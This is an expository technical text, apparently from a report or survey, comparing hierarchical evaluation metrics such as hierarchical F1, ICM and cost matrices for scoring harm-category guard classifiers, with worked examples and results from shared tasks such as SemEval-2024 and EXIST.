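Per-item averaging with β = 0.5 does better than any row of the table. A Violence item would then score 1.00 for the correct leaf, 0.91 for Physical harm, 0.71 for Unsafe, 0.67 for Weapons, 0.45 for Sexual abuse, 0.33 for either leaf under Sexual abuse and 0 for Safe. Guessing between leaves also no longer gives a better expected score than choosing their parent. A coin toss between Violence and Weapons still has an expected score of 0.83, but this is now well below the parent's 0.91. This is a reasonable starting point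 for using hF with a guard model, although the scores still come from counting nodes rather than measuring harm.

### Hierarchical F1 is ordinary F1 over all the nodes

hF is less exotic than it looks. Plaud and colleagues prove that it equals ordinary F1 if the classifier treats every node as a separate yes-or-no label and always predicts a node's ancestors along with the node. They call such predictions coherent. The result holds for both pooled and per-item averages.

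If the predicted labels already include their ancestors, adding the ancestors changes nothing, so hierarchical precision (hP) equals ordinary precision and hierarchical recall equals ordinary recall.

In the worked example, pooled hF is therefore the micro-F1 over eight labels: Safe, Unsafe, two broad classes and four leaves. Sorting the errors by level shows where each classifier loses points.

| Level | True nodes | A: missed / wrongly added | B: missed / wrongly added | C: missed / wrongly added |
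|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 200 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Broad class | 200 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 20 |
| Leaf | 200 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Total | 1,400 | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 40 / 40 |

A binary safety score uses only the Unsafe row, where all the errors are A's. Pooled hF adds the other rows with equal weight per node, so C's errors about the type of harm end up counting as much as A's errors about whether there is any harm. Publishing the rows separately would keep the two kinds of error distinct and take no more work than computing the total.

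The equivalence also means some researchers report hF without calling it that. If a model outputs the full path, such as Unsafe, Physical harm and Violence, its micro-F1 over all nodes is its pooled hF. This isn't true of micro-F1 over leaves alone, which gives B and C no credit for a correct broad class.

A model that scores every node independently might predict Violence but not its parent, Physical harm. Ordinary F1 counts the missing parent as an error, whereas hF adds it before scoring. Such inconsistent predictions seem to be rare in practice. Plaud and colleagues recomputed F1 on four text datasets, accepting a predicted node as correct only if the model had also predicted all its ancestors, and the micro-F1 scores changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

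Even so, their hierarchical scores ranked some models differently from ordinary F1. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, a model called HGCLR came sixth of nine on micro-F1 but had the highest hierarchical score, narrowly ahead of a simple baseline. The hierarchy probably had little to do with this, since few predictions were incoherent. Plaud and colleagues computed micro-F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but for hF they took the area under a precision-recall curve over all thresholds, because the best threshold varies from text to text. It is below 0.35 in the example with the 35% leaf, but above 0.35 in another example where one leaf has a probability of 55% and another 35%. A difference between a published F1 and a published hF can therefore reflect a different decision rule as well as a different score.

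### Hierarchical F1 in a shared task

Many harmful items have several types, and the set-based definition handles them by merging the ancestor sets of all their labels. A plan to shoot someone might be both Violence and Weapons, which gives the true set {Unsafe, Physical harm, Violence, Weapons}. A classifier that returns only Violence gets three of the four nodes and no wrong ones, so its hF is 0.86.

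SemEval-2024 Task 4, a competition on detecting persuasion techniques in memes, used this form of the score. A meme could have several techniques, such as smears and slogans, or none. The organizers' *Illustration of the Hierarchical Evaluation Function* works through an example in which the true label is node 2.2 and a team predicts nodes 1.2 and 2.1. Leaving out the root, the predicted set is {1, 1.2, 2, 2.1} and the true set is {2, 2.2}. They share only node 2, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the team had predicted only 2.1, the correct leaf's sibling, F1 would have been 0.50. An extra guess in an unrelated branch therefore lowers the score, unlike choosing a random leaf over a vague label.

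*CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (Nayak and Kosseim, 2024) describes an entry in the text-only part of the competition, which had 20 techniques. Nayak and Kosseim ignored the hierarchy and predicted only leaves. This doesn't in itself lower the hF score, because the scorer adds the ancestors. They combined three language models and chose the threshold for each technique, between 0.01 and 0.7, that gave the best validation scores.

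| Test language | Baseline hF | Nayak and Kosseim | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.369 | 0.578 | 0.754 |
| Bulgarian | 0.284 | 0.449 | 0.568 |
| North Macedonian | 0.307 | 0.395 | 0.512 |
| Arabic | 0.359 | 0.381 | 0.476 |

The system placed 22nd of 33 in English. Nayak and Kosseim suspect that their thresholds and some of their added training data introduced noise.

Partial credit raises the low end of the hF scale, so a score of 0.578 doesn't mean a classifier was right a little over half the time. In the worked example, a classifier that always chose the correct leaf's sibling would have an hF of 0.67 on the harmful items without ever naming the right type. The size of this effect depends on the depth of the tree, so hF values from different taxonomies aren't comparable. Scores within one competition are more comparable because every team has the same tree and test items,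 but two teams can still get the same score for very different mistakes.

*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) adopts this setup, using the SemEval memes as its main dataset and hierarchical F1 as its score.

### Counting only up to the lowest common ancestor

Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) argue in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* that adding every ancestor over-penalizes errors at nodes with many ancestors. They instead add ancestors only up to the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted labels.

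In the earlier example of a Violence item labelled Weapons, the lowest common ancestor is Physical harm, so the true set is {Physical harm, Violence} and the predicted set is {Physical harm, Weapons}. Each set has two nodes and they share one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The Unsafe node no longer counts because it is above the lowest common ancestor.

| Label given to a Violence item | hF | Lowest-common-ancestor F1 |
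|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Weapons | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adult sexual content | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.33 |

"Over-penalizes" is a strange word here because, in a tree with one label per item, any ancestors above the lowest common ancestor belong to both the true and predicted sets, so including them raises the score. Kosmopoulos and colleagues object to that as well, calling it undesirable that adding levels above two labels should improve the score for confusing them. Kiritchenko and colleagues disagree, as they wanted confusions deep in the tree to be penalized less. Under the lowest-common-ancestor version, confusing two siblings scores 0.50 at any depth.

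For guard models, Kosmopoulos and colleagues make the stronger argument. A developer can add a level to a harm taxonomy for convenience, and it would be odd if that made confusing adult and child sexual content a less serious error. Their version also stops a wrong sibling category from scoring higher than a plain "Unsafe", though the two still score the same.

The complaint about over-penalizing makes more sense when a category has two parents. Suppose a taxonomy put Child sexual abuse under both Sexual abuse and a new broad class, Child safety. A classifier that labeled an item of Adult sexual content as Child sexual abuse would then have four predicted nodes instead of three. The extra node, Child safety, would be wrong, so hF would fall from 0.67 to 0.57. Kosmopoulos and colleagues get the same drop in a case with the same structure. Their version of the measure follows the shortest path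 between the two labels, which goes through Sexual abuse and skips the other parent, so the score is 0.50 with or without Child safety.

The stability they count as an advantage is less clearly one if the second parent matters to the operator. When a classifier labels child sexual abuse as adult content, it also fails to report a child safety problem. Unlike the lowest-common-ancestor version, hF counts that failure.

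Items with several labels need an extra step because there is no longer a single pair of labels to connect. Kosmopoulos and colleagues match each true label with the nearest predicted label, and each predicted label with the nearest true one. They then expand the true and predicted sets with the nodes on the paths up to each pair's lowest common ancestor. Suppose the plan to shoot someone is both Violence and Weapons, and the classifier returns only Violence. The true set is then {Physical harm, Violence, Weapons}, the predicted set is {Physical harm, Violence}, and F1 is 0.80.

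This matching can distinguish errors that have the same hF. In one of their examples, a system finds the correct label but adds a wrong one. The wrong label adds one node whether it is a sibling of the correct label or branches off a level higher, so hF is 0.89 in both cases. The lowest-common-ancestor F1 is 0.80 for the sibling and 0.67 for the more distant label.

This method is more complicated to calculate. A label can have more than one nearest match, and redundant connections change the result. In another example from Kosmopoulos and colleagues, removing one redundant connection lowers F1 from 0.6 to 0.5. Finding the smallest set of connections exactly is so slow that they use an approximation. They also delete any label that is an ancestor of another label in the same set, because otherwise a system could raise its score by listing ancestors.

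The choice between hF and the lowest-common-ancestor F1 matters more for some hierarchies than for others. Kosmopoulos and colleagues rescored the entries in two competitions on sorting web pages and encyclopedia abstracts into tens of thousands of categories or more. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between the two measures was 0.98 for 15 systems on a dataset with a tree and mostly one label per item. It was 0.85 for 17 systems on a dataset where categories could have several parents and items often had several labels.

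One of those 17 systems listed every category on the path to its chosen leaf. It returned an average of 10.6 labels per item, when the true average was under two, and came last on flat accuracy, at 4.7%. But it ranked sixth on hF and ninth on the lowest-common-ancestor F1. Kosmopoulos and colleagues examined the system more closely and concluded that it was not that bad, so its low flat accuracy came mostly from listing ancestors that the other systems left implicit.

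Most of the harm taxonomies that guard developers use are trees, so hF and the score proposed by Kosmopoulos and colleagues would probably rank guards similarly overall. The exception is a missed harm, which is the most important error. Under the proposed score, labelling a Violence item Safe earns 0.33 because the two categories share only the root, which Kosmopoulos and colleagues count in their worked cases. Labelling the item Adult sexual content also earns 0.33. Averaged per item, A and C tie exactly at 0.987, and B scores 0.990. Kosmopoulos and colleagues wrote that they had found no case where an existing set-based score behaved better than theirs. A gun request labelled Safe is such a case, since per-item hF at least ranks that error below labelling the request sexual.

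## Does the tree make missed harm the worst error?

Whether missed harm is the worst error depends on where Safe sits in the tree. In the worked example, every harm is under one node, Unsafe, and Safe is outside it, so a missed harm gets a hierarchical F1 (hF) of 0, the lowest score. Removing the Unsafe node or counting the root can change that, even though the classifiers make the same errors.

### Without the Unsafe node

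Some taxonomies, such as Opir and SingGuard, place safe content next to the harm classes. In the worked example, this puts Safe directly under the root, beside Physical harm and Sexual abuse. A Violence item now has two true nodes, Physical harm and Violence, and the 1,000 items have 1,200 true nodes in total.

| | Classifier A (misses harm) | Classifier B (confuses siblings) | Classifier C (confuses branches) |
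|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted nodes | 1,180 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Shared nodes | 1,160 | 1,180 | 1,160 |
| Pooled hF | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Per-item hF | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Pooled hF now ranks A above C, so calling violence "safe" scores better than calling it sexual abuse. A missed harm produces three errors, omitting two true nodes and adding one wrong node, while a cross-branch confusion produces four, omitting two and adding two. Per-item averaging separated A from C in the original tree but now ties them, because both errors score 0.

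Scoring misrouted harm the same as missed harm could be defended if each review team discards whatever isn't its own, since a misrouted item would be lost too. It makes no sense for a filter that blocks anything harmful. Predicting any harm type implies Unsafe, so whoever computes the score can easily fix this by adding the Unsafe node to both the true and predicted sets, without retraining the classifier.

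### Counting the root

Kiritchenko and colleagues left the root out of hF. Counting the root gives every wrong label some credit, including Safe. With the Unsafe node restored, a missed Violence item has the true set {root, Unsafe, Physical harm, Violence} and the predicted set {root, Safe}. The two sets share only the root, so hF is 2/6, or 0.33.

| Tree | Root | Missed harm | Cross-branch confusion | Sibling confusion |
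|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Unsafe | Left out | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| With Unsafe | Counted | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Without Unsafe | Left out | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Without Unsafe | Counted | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the tree has an Unsafe node, counting the root narrows the gap between a missed harm and a cross-branch confusion, but the missed harm is still the worse error. Without that node, counting the root makes the cross-branch confusion the worse error, even for a single item.

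Counting the root keeps hF defined when a classifier correctly returns no categories. Many multi-label classifiers have no Safe label and return no categories for safe content. If the root is not counted, the true and predicted sets are both empty for a correctly handled safe item, and hF is 0/0. *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification* (Amigó and Delgado, 2022) counts the root to avoid such undefined cases.

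Their experiment on hospital discharge reports shows how much this can affect a score. The task was to code adverse events using a hierarchy of diseases, and 84% of the reports had no such event. A baseline that never assigned a code got an hF of 0.890, close to the best tested system's 0.908. The same baseline got 0.840 on an example-based F1 that ignored the hierarchy. The difference comes from credit for the root, which works out at about 0.32 for each report whose codes the baseline missed completely.

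A guard that never flagged anything would benefit in the same way. Giving Safe its own node avoids the problem, and so does awarding full marks when both sets are empty.

### A rule for placing Safe

These cases support computing hF on a tree that has every harm under a single Unsafe node and Safe beside that node, leaving out the root and averaging scores over items. A missed harm then scores 0, and any wrong harm type scores above 0 because it shares the Unsafe node with the correct type. This holds however many levels the tree has.

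The rule fixes only the order of the errors. In the worked example, 20 missed harms lower the average as much as 30 cross-branch confusions or 60 sibling confusions. These ratios come from the number of levels in the tree, and nobody chose them. If each leaf had five nodes in its set instead of three, a cross-branch confusion would score 0.20 instead of 0.33, closer to the score for a missed harm. A team that considers missing harm ten times as bad as misnaming it needs to set the penalty for each type of error explicitly.

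The rule also gives a false alarm the same score of 0 as a missed harm. Pooled hF still barely separates A from C under this rule. Pooling penalizes a missed harm more than a confusion between harm types only in a shallower tree, with the types directly under Unsafe. In that tree, a missed harm produces three node errors and a confusion between types produces two.

### Weighting categories by how rare they are

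hF counts every node equally, whether it contains half the test set or three items. Amigó and Delgado proposed a score that gives rare categories more weight, based on the Information Contrast Model (ICM). It measures each category's information content in bits:

IC(category) = −log₂(share of items in the category or anything below it)

The root contains every item, so its information content is 0. In the worked example, Safe contains 80% of the items and has 0.32 bits. Unsafe has 2.32 bits. Each broad class has 3.32 and each leaf 4.32, because halving a category's share adds one bit.

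When each item has one true label and one predicted label, the score is

ICM = 3 × IC(lowest common ancestor) − IC(true label) − IC(predicted label)

| Label given to a Violence item | Calculation | ICM (bits) | hF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (correct) | 3 × 4.32 − 4.32 − 4.32 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| Physical harm (parent) | 3 × 3.32 − 4.32 − 3.32 | 2.32 | 0.80 |
| Weapons (sibling) | 3 × 3.32 − 4.32 − 4.32 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
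| Unsafe | 3 × 2.32 − 4.32 − 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Sexual abuse (wrong broad class) | 3 × 2.32 − 4.32 − 3.32 | −0.68 | 0.40 |
| Adult sexual content (cross-branch) | 3 × 2.32 − 4.32 − 4.32 | −1.68 | 0.33 |
| Safe (missed harm) | 3 × 0 − 4.32 − 0.32 | −4.64 | 0 |

ICM ranks these errors in the same order as hF, and the penalties are in nearly the same proportions. A sibling scores 3 bits below the correct label, a cross-branch label 6 bits below and Safe almost 9. ICM also has the same odd incentive to guess as hF, since the wrong sibling scores higher than the label Unsafe, which is true.

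Averaged over all 1,000 items, A scores 0.94 bits, B 1.06 and C 1.00, against 1.12 for a perfect classifier. So ICM ranks them B, C, A, the order most people would probably choose for a filter.

A safe item labelled Violence also scores −4.64, because swapping the true and predicted labels leaves the formula unchanged. But the two mistakes lower a classifier's average by different amounts. A correct Safe label scores only 0.32 bits, so the false alarm scores about 5 bits less than a correct answer would, while the missed harm scores about 9 bits less. The difference arises because violence is rarer than safe content in the test set, and it would disappear if the two were equally common.

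The symmetry is a choice. The model comes from work on text similarity by Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2017), in *An Axiomatic Account of Similarity*, who wanted an asymmetric measure. They cite findings that people judge North Korea to be closer to China than China is to North Korea. The general formula has separate weights for the information in the two things it compares:

ICM = α₁ × IC(predicted) + α₂ × IC(true) − β × IC(both together)

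Amigó and Delgado set both α weights to 2 and β to 3, which makes the score symmetric. Raising α₁ to 2.2 and lowering α₂ to 1.8 would stay within the range they allow. A missed Violence item would then score −5.44 and the false alarm −3.84, while scores for correct labels would not change.

The general formula also handles items with several labels. The information in two categories together is the sum of their information contents minus that of their lowest common ancestor, so the shared part is counted once. A plan to shoot someone, labelled both Violence and Weapons, therefore has 4.32 + 4.32 − 3.32 = 5.32 bits. A classifier that returns only Violence captures 4.32 of those bits.

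### Which formal properties the scores have

Amigó and Delgado compared scores by listing six properties that a good one might have. They don't claim that every application needs all six.

| Property | Meaning | hF | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | A correct label raises the score | Yes | Yes |
| True category specificity | Getting a rare category right counts for more than getting a common one right | No | Yes |
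| Wrong category specificity | Wrongly predicting a rare category costs more than wrongly predicting a common one | No | Yes |
| Hierarchical proximity | Among equally common categories, a wrong label nearer the true one scores higher | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-label monotonicity | Each further correct label on an item raises the score | Yes | Yes |
| Label versus item quantity | Correct labels on several items count for more than the same number on one item | Yes | No |

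They then tested the scores on artificial data with 700 categories, comparing pairs of outputs in which one was designed to have worse errors. When the worse output had more of its missing labels in rare categories, ICM ranked every pair correctly, while hF ranked 47% correctly, which is about chance. Both scores ranked every pair correctly when the better output replaced true labels with siblings and the worse one replaced them with random categories. When the outputs differed in how the errors were spread over items with many or few labels, ICM ranked 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.9% for hF.

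These results have limited relevance to missed harm because hierarchical proximity applies only to categories that are equally common, and Safe is usually far more common than any single harm type. A score can therefore satisfy hierarchical proximity and still penalize a missed harm less than a wrong harm type.

It is also doubtful whether a guard's score should reward rarity. In Amigó and Delgado's example, a doctor learns more from a rare symptom in a medical report than from a common complaint. But a harm's share of a safety benchmark often reflects how many examples the benchmark's developers collected or generated, and is weak evidence of how dangerous the harm is.

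### When ICM prefers a missed harm

ICM can give a missed harm a better score than a wrong harm type even when the tree follows the design rule. Suppose the worked example had only 5 items of Child sexual abuse and 95 of Adult sexual content. The rarer category would have an information content of 7.64 bits. A Violence item labelled Child sexual abuse would score −5.00, which is worse than the −4.64 it would score if labelled Safe.

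By the formula, this happens to a cross-branch confusion whenever

share of the predicted type < share of safe items × (share of unsafe items)³

In the worked example, the threshold is 0.8 × 0.2³, or 0.64% of the test set. If half the items were harmful, it would rise to 6.25%. Large taxonomies easily fall below either figure. The table compares the worked example with a tree the size of Shieldstral's, which has 52 leaves, assuming the leaves are equally common and come in sibling pairs.

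| Test set | Correct leaf | Sibling | Cross-branch | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe, 4 leaves | 4.32 | 1.32 | −1.68 | −4.64 |
| 50% safe, 4 leaves | 3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% safe, 52 leaves | 8.02 | 5.02 | −9.08 | −8.34 |
| 50% safe, 52 leaves | 6.70 | 3.70 | −10.40 | −7.70 |

With 52 leaves, ICM scores calling a kidnapping plan safe better than assigning it to the wrong broad class, in both mixes of safe and harmful content. This is due to wrong category specificity, one of the two properties that hF lacks. Naming a rare harm is a very specific claim, so ICM penalizes it heavily when it is wrong. Per-item hF, with the root left out, gives missed harm the lowest score in all four rows.

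The scores also change with the mix of test items, even when the classifier behaves the same way. Adding safe items to a benchmark raises the information content of every harm type, so ICM values from two test sets aren't comparable even if both use the same taxonomy.

### How the EXIST competitions score sexism

The main use of ICM on harmful content is EXIST, an annual competition on detecting sexism in social media. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) describes three tasks in which systems had to decide whether a tweet concerned sexism, what its author intended, and which of five types of sexism it contained. The labels for intention were Direct (the tweet is itself sexist), Reported (it recounts a sexist incident) and Judgemental (it condemns one).

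The organizers' tree follows the design rule. Its first level has two categories, sexist and not sexist, and all the finer labels are under sexist. Unlike the SemEval competition on sexism, which scored types on sexist posts alone, EXIST keeps "not sexist" as a possible answer in all three tasks. The organizers' reason is that confusing a sexist category with "not sexist" is "more severe than a confusion between two sexist subcategories". They add that ordinary F1 penalizes the two equally. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tree and the reason, as does *Why EXIST?*, the page for the latest edition, EXIST 2026, which covers memes and videos. The organizers treat the difference in severity as obvious and give no evidence for it in any of these sources. Their wording covers confusion in both directions, so it makes false alarms as serious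 as missed sexism.

ICM only partly meets this requirement. The 2023 test set for the intention task had 980 non-sexist tweets, 396 Direct, 123 Reported and 153 Judgemental. Putting those counts into the formula gives the score for every possible answer and reproduces the published scores of the organizers' baselines.

| True label | Labelled Not sexist | Labelled Direct | Labelled Reported | Labelled Judgemental |
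|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sexist | 0.75 | −2.81 | −4.50 | −4.19 |
| Direct | −2.81 | 2.06 | −1.92 | −1.60 |
| Reported | −4.50 | −1.92 | 3.75 | −3.29 |
| Judgemental | −4.19 | −1.60 | −3.29 | 3.43 |

Under ICM, "not sexist" is the lowest-scoring answer for any given sexist tweet, as the organizers intended. But missing one sexist tweet can score higher than choosing the wrong category for another. Labelling a Direct tweet, which is itself sexist, "not sexist" scores −2.81. Labelling a Reported tweet Judgemental scores −3.29, although it only confuses two kinds of complaint about sexism. ICM penalizes this confusion more because both labels are rare. Per-item hF would give the missed tweet 0 and the confusion 0.50, which fits the organizers' stated reason better.

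ICM did change some results. In the 2023 task on types of sexism, two submissions had similar macro-F1 scores, 0.320 and 0.313, but their ICM scores were −0.84 and −1.89. Plaza and colleagues explain that the second submission and three others scored so low because they assigned many non-sexist tweets to types of sexism. All four scored below a baseline that labelled every tweet "not sexist".

Raw ICM scores are hard to interpret, so the organizers also rescale them. In 2023, a score of 1 meant a perfect output and 0 meant giving every tweet the rarest label. By that method, the "not sexist" baseline got 0.47 on the intention task, even though it detects no sexism. In 2025, 0 instead meant an output with no labels. By the 2025 method, the same baseline would get 0.19, and the winning system would drop from 0.78 to 0.66.

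This bias toward predicting no harm can be much stronger when annotators disagree. Six people labelled each tweet in 2023, and the organizers also compared systems with the full spread of votes, using a version of the score called ICM-Soft. In ICM-Soft, a label counts as more informative if few tweets reach the same level of agreement on it. When the organizers scored single-label answers this way, treating each as a prediction with 100% confidence, only two submissions to the intention task beat the "not sexist" baseline. None did in the task on types, where the baseline scored −8.71 and the best submission −9.14. Even an oracle that always chose the labels with the most votes scored only −8.38 on that task.

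Plaza and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for errors in rare categories and to the full confidence given to each answer. Systems that report probabilities can partly avoid it. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that multiplied the probability that a meme was sexist by the probability of each type of sexism given that it was. The system came first on types of sexism in memes when scored against the spread of votes. A guard that returns a single label lacks this protection, so anyone who scores it with ICM should also score a classifier that labels everything Safe.

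## How can unequal error costs be written into a score?

A score can assign a cost to each error and report the average cost per item, so a lower score is better. The costs can come from the tree, which makes the score a taxonomic loss, or from a table that a team fills in. The costs also determine which label a classifier should give when it is unsure.

### Costs taken from the tree

Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe the typical cost for a pair of labels as path length, the number of steps through the tree from the true label to the predicted one. Getting from Violence to Weapons takes two steps, up to Physical harm and down again. Getting from Violence to Safe takes four, up through Physical harm and Unsafe to the root and then down to Safe.

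Another taxonomic loss is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted categories. A category's height is the number of steps down to the furthest leaf below it, so Physical harm has a height of 1, Unsafe 2 and the root 3. Predicting Weapons for a Violence item gives a loss of 1, and predicting Safe gives a loss of 3. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss only for classifiers that always predict a leaf. It would work badly for broader labels, because correctly labelling a Violence item as Physical harm would give a loss of 1, the same as wrongly labelling it as Weapons.

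Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, add a penalty for specific predictions:

cost = path length + c × depth of the predicted label

Depth is the number of steps from the root, and c is between 0 and 1. A correct label now also gets a penalty, so the last column below shows each error's penalty minus the correct label's, with c = 0.5.

| Error | Path length | Path length, no Unsafe node | Ancestor height | Ancestor height, no Unsafe node | Path length with depth penalty |
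|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling confusion | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-branch confusion | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missed harm | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| False alarm (a leaf label) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Under path length, classifier A, which misses harm, has a total cost of 80 for its 20 errors. Classifier C, which confuses branches, also has a total of 80, and B, which confuses siblings, has 40. These totals equal the node errors behind pooled hF because, as Cao and colleagues prove, path length is the number of categories below the root that contain one of the two labels but not the other. Without the Unsafe node, A's total drops to 60 while C's stays at 80, so A ranks above C, as it does under pooled hF.

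Ancestor height works better, scoring A at 60, C at 40 and B at 20. That order is sensible for a filter, but A and C tie at 40 if the tree has no Unsafe node.

Path length and ancestor height are symmetric, so swapping the true and predicted labels doesn't change the cost. Blocking advice on how to "kill it" in the market therefore costs the same as letting through a request for help building a gun. The depth penalty breaks the symmetry in the wrong direction for a filter, because Safe is near the top of the tree and predicting it gets a smaller penalty. A missed harm costs 4 − 2c more than the right label, and a false alarm costs 4 + 2c more.

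The other problem, as with hF, is that the ratios between the penalties depend on how many levels the tree has. Kosmopoulos and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to give more weight to steps near the top. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, the penalty is 2 for a sibling confusion, 6 for a cross-branch confusion and 11 for a missed harm. The penalty for a false alarm is also 11, because each step has the same weight in both directions.

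Scoring items with several labels requires a rule for pairing true labels with predicted ones. Suppose a plan to shoot someone is both Violence and Weapons, and a classifier returns only Violence. Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe a measure from a text classification competition in which each label can be in only one pair, so Weapons is left over and incurs a fixed maximum cost. Their own variant lets labels be in more than one pair, so Weapons can pair with the predicted Violence label at a cost of 2.

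### Setting the costs directly

A cost matrix lists the cost of every prediction for every true label. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to build and use one. One possible matrix for the worked example, shown below, assigns 10 to a missed harm, 1 to a false alarm, and half the path length to a confusion between harm types.

| Predicted label | Cost if the item is Safe | Cost if the item is Violence |
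|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 |
| Physical harm | 1 | 0.5 |
| Violence | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons | 1 | 1 |
| Sexual abuse | 1 | 1.5 |
| Adult sexual content or Child sexual abuse | 1 | 2 |

The total cost is now 200 for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. Missed harms and false alarms have separate costs, and adding a level to the taxonomy needn't change either. A team can also make exceptions for particular pairs of categories. It might set a far higher cost for labelling child sexual abuse as adult content than for confusing Violence with Weapons, although both errors are between sibling categories. The cost of the reverse mistake, labelling adult content as child sexual abuse, might be lower, or higher if that label triggers a report to the police.

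Someone has to justify the costs in the matrix. The worked example has five possible true labels and eight possible predictions, so its matrix has 40 entries. A tree the size of Shieldstral's, with Safe and Unsafe added, would have 53 true labels and 92 predictions, giving 4,876 entries, too many to justify one at a time. Setting a few general costs with some exceptions is more realistic, but even those require evidence about the consequences of errors, which the tree doesn't contain.

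Elkan gives some basic checks for assigned costs. A wrong label should cost more than the right one for the same item. If false alarms cost nothing, for example, flagging everything minimizes the total cost. If one prediction costs at least as much as another whatever the true label is, there is never a reason to choose the first.

All the costs should also use the same baseline. Elkan criticizes the cost matrix of a widely used dataset of loan applicants, in which lending to someone who defaults costs 5 and rejecting someone who would have repaid costs 1. The 5 is an actual loss, but the 1 is a lost profit. Rejecting an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash either way, so the two entries for rejection should be equal. If the bank gets each of the four combinations of decision and outcome once, it loses 4, whereas lending to four people who repay would earn it 4. The difference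 is 8, but the matrix gives a difference of 6 because its total costs for the two cases are 6 and 0.

A guard has a similar problem if answering a safe request costs 0 and blocking it costs 1 because the user loses a useful answer. This doesn't change which decision is best for a given request, because only the difference between the two costs matters. But it affects the totals, so average costs from test sets with different shares of harmful content may not be comparable.

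Computer security has used a matrix of this kind. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) reports on a competition to label network connections as normal or as one of four categories of attack. Missing an attack carried a penalty of 1 to 4, depending on the category, while a false alarm or a wrong category carried a penalty of 1 or 2. For a probe, in which someone scans a network for weaknesses, the penalty was only 1 for a miss but 2 for labelling it as a different attack. The matrix let the organizers penalize a wrong category more than a miss for probes, and less than a miss for the two categories with the highest penalties for misses.

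The winning entry had an average cost of 0.233 on 311,029 test connections. It labelled 14,527 of the 16,189 remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, as normal. At 4 points each, those misses account for about 80% of its total cost. A low average cost, like a high F1, can therefore hide a serious weakness unless the organizers also publish the error counts, as they did here.

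A trivial baseline is useful too. Labelling every connection as a denial-of-service attack, the most common category, would have cost 0.522 on average, which beats the worst of the 24 entries, at 0.941. (Elkan gives the 0.522 for labelling everything a probe, but by the published matrix that would cost 1.04.)

### The score determines the best label

Suppose a classifier assigns these probabilities to a request: Safe 0.45, Violence 0.20, Weapons 0.15, Adult sexual content 0.10 and Child sexual abuse 0.10. Safe is the most likely leaf, so choosing it gives the highest expected exact-label accuracy. But the probabilities of the four harms add up to 0.55, so the request is more likely to be harmful than safe.

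For any table of costs, the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a label = sum over true leaves of (probability of the leaf × cost of the label if that leaf is true)

Under path length, answering Safe costs 0 if the request is safe and 4 if it belongs to any harm category, so its expected cost is 0.55 × 4 = 2.20. Answering Unsafe costs 2 in either case. The table gives the results for other labels, using the cost matrix above and per-item hF (higher is better) with the root left out.

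| Label | Probability | Expected path length | Expected cost from the matrix | Expected hF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.45 | 2.20 | 5.500 | 0.45 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.28 |
| Physical harm | 0.35 | 2.30 | 0.925 | 0.36 |
| Violence | 0.20 | 2.90 | 1.000 | 0.37 |
| Weapons | 0.15 | 3.00 | 1.050 | 0.35 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1.075 | 0.30 |
| Adult sexual content | 0.10 | 3.40 | 1.250 | 0.28 |

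For the same classifier and probabilities, the best answer is Unsafe under path length, Physical harm under the matrix, and Safe under hF.

When path length is the cost of an error, the best answer is the deepest category with a probability above 0.5, as Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) proved in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*. Moving down one level shortens the path by one step if the move is right and lengthens it by one if it is wrong, so it reduces the expected path length only when it is more likely right than wrong. Here, moving from the root to Unsafe reduces the expected path length because Unsafe has a probability of 0.55, but moving on to Physical harm does not because its probability is only 0.35.

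Under this rule, the classifier uses the tree to give a true but general answer when a specific one would be a guess. In an example from *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), a model can be 99% confident that a tumor is malignant, which is enough to alert a doctor, without being confident of a more specific diagnosis.

If the classifier has to choose a leaf, Safe has the lowest expected path length, at 2.20, and the lowest expected ancestor height, at 1.65 compared with 1.90 for Violence. A taxonomic loss can therefore favor letting a probably harmful request through because the harm is spread over several types while Safe is a single leaf.

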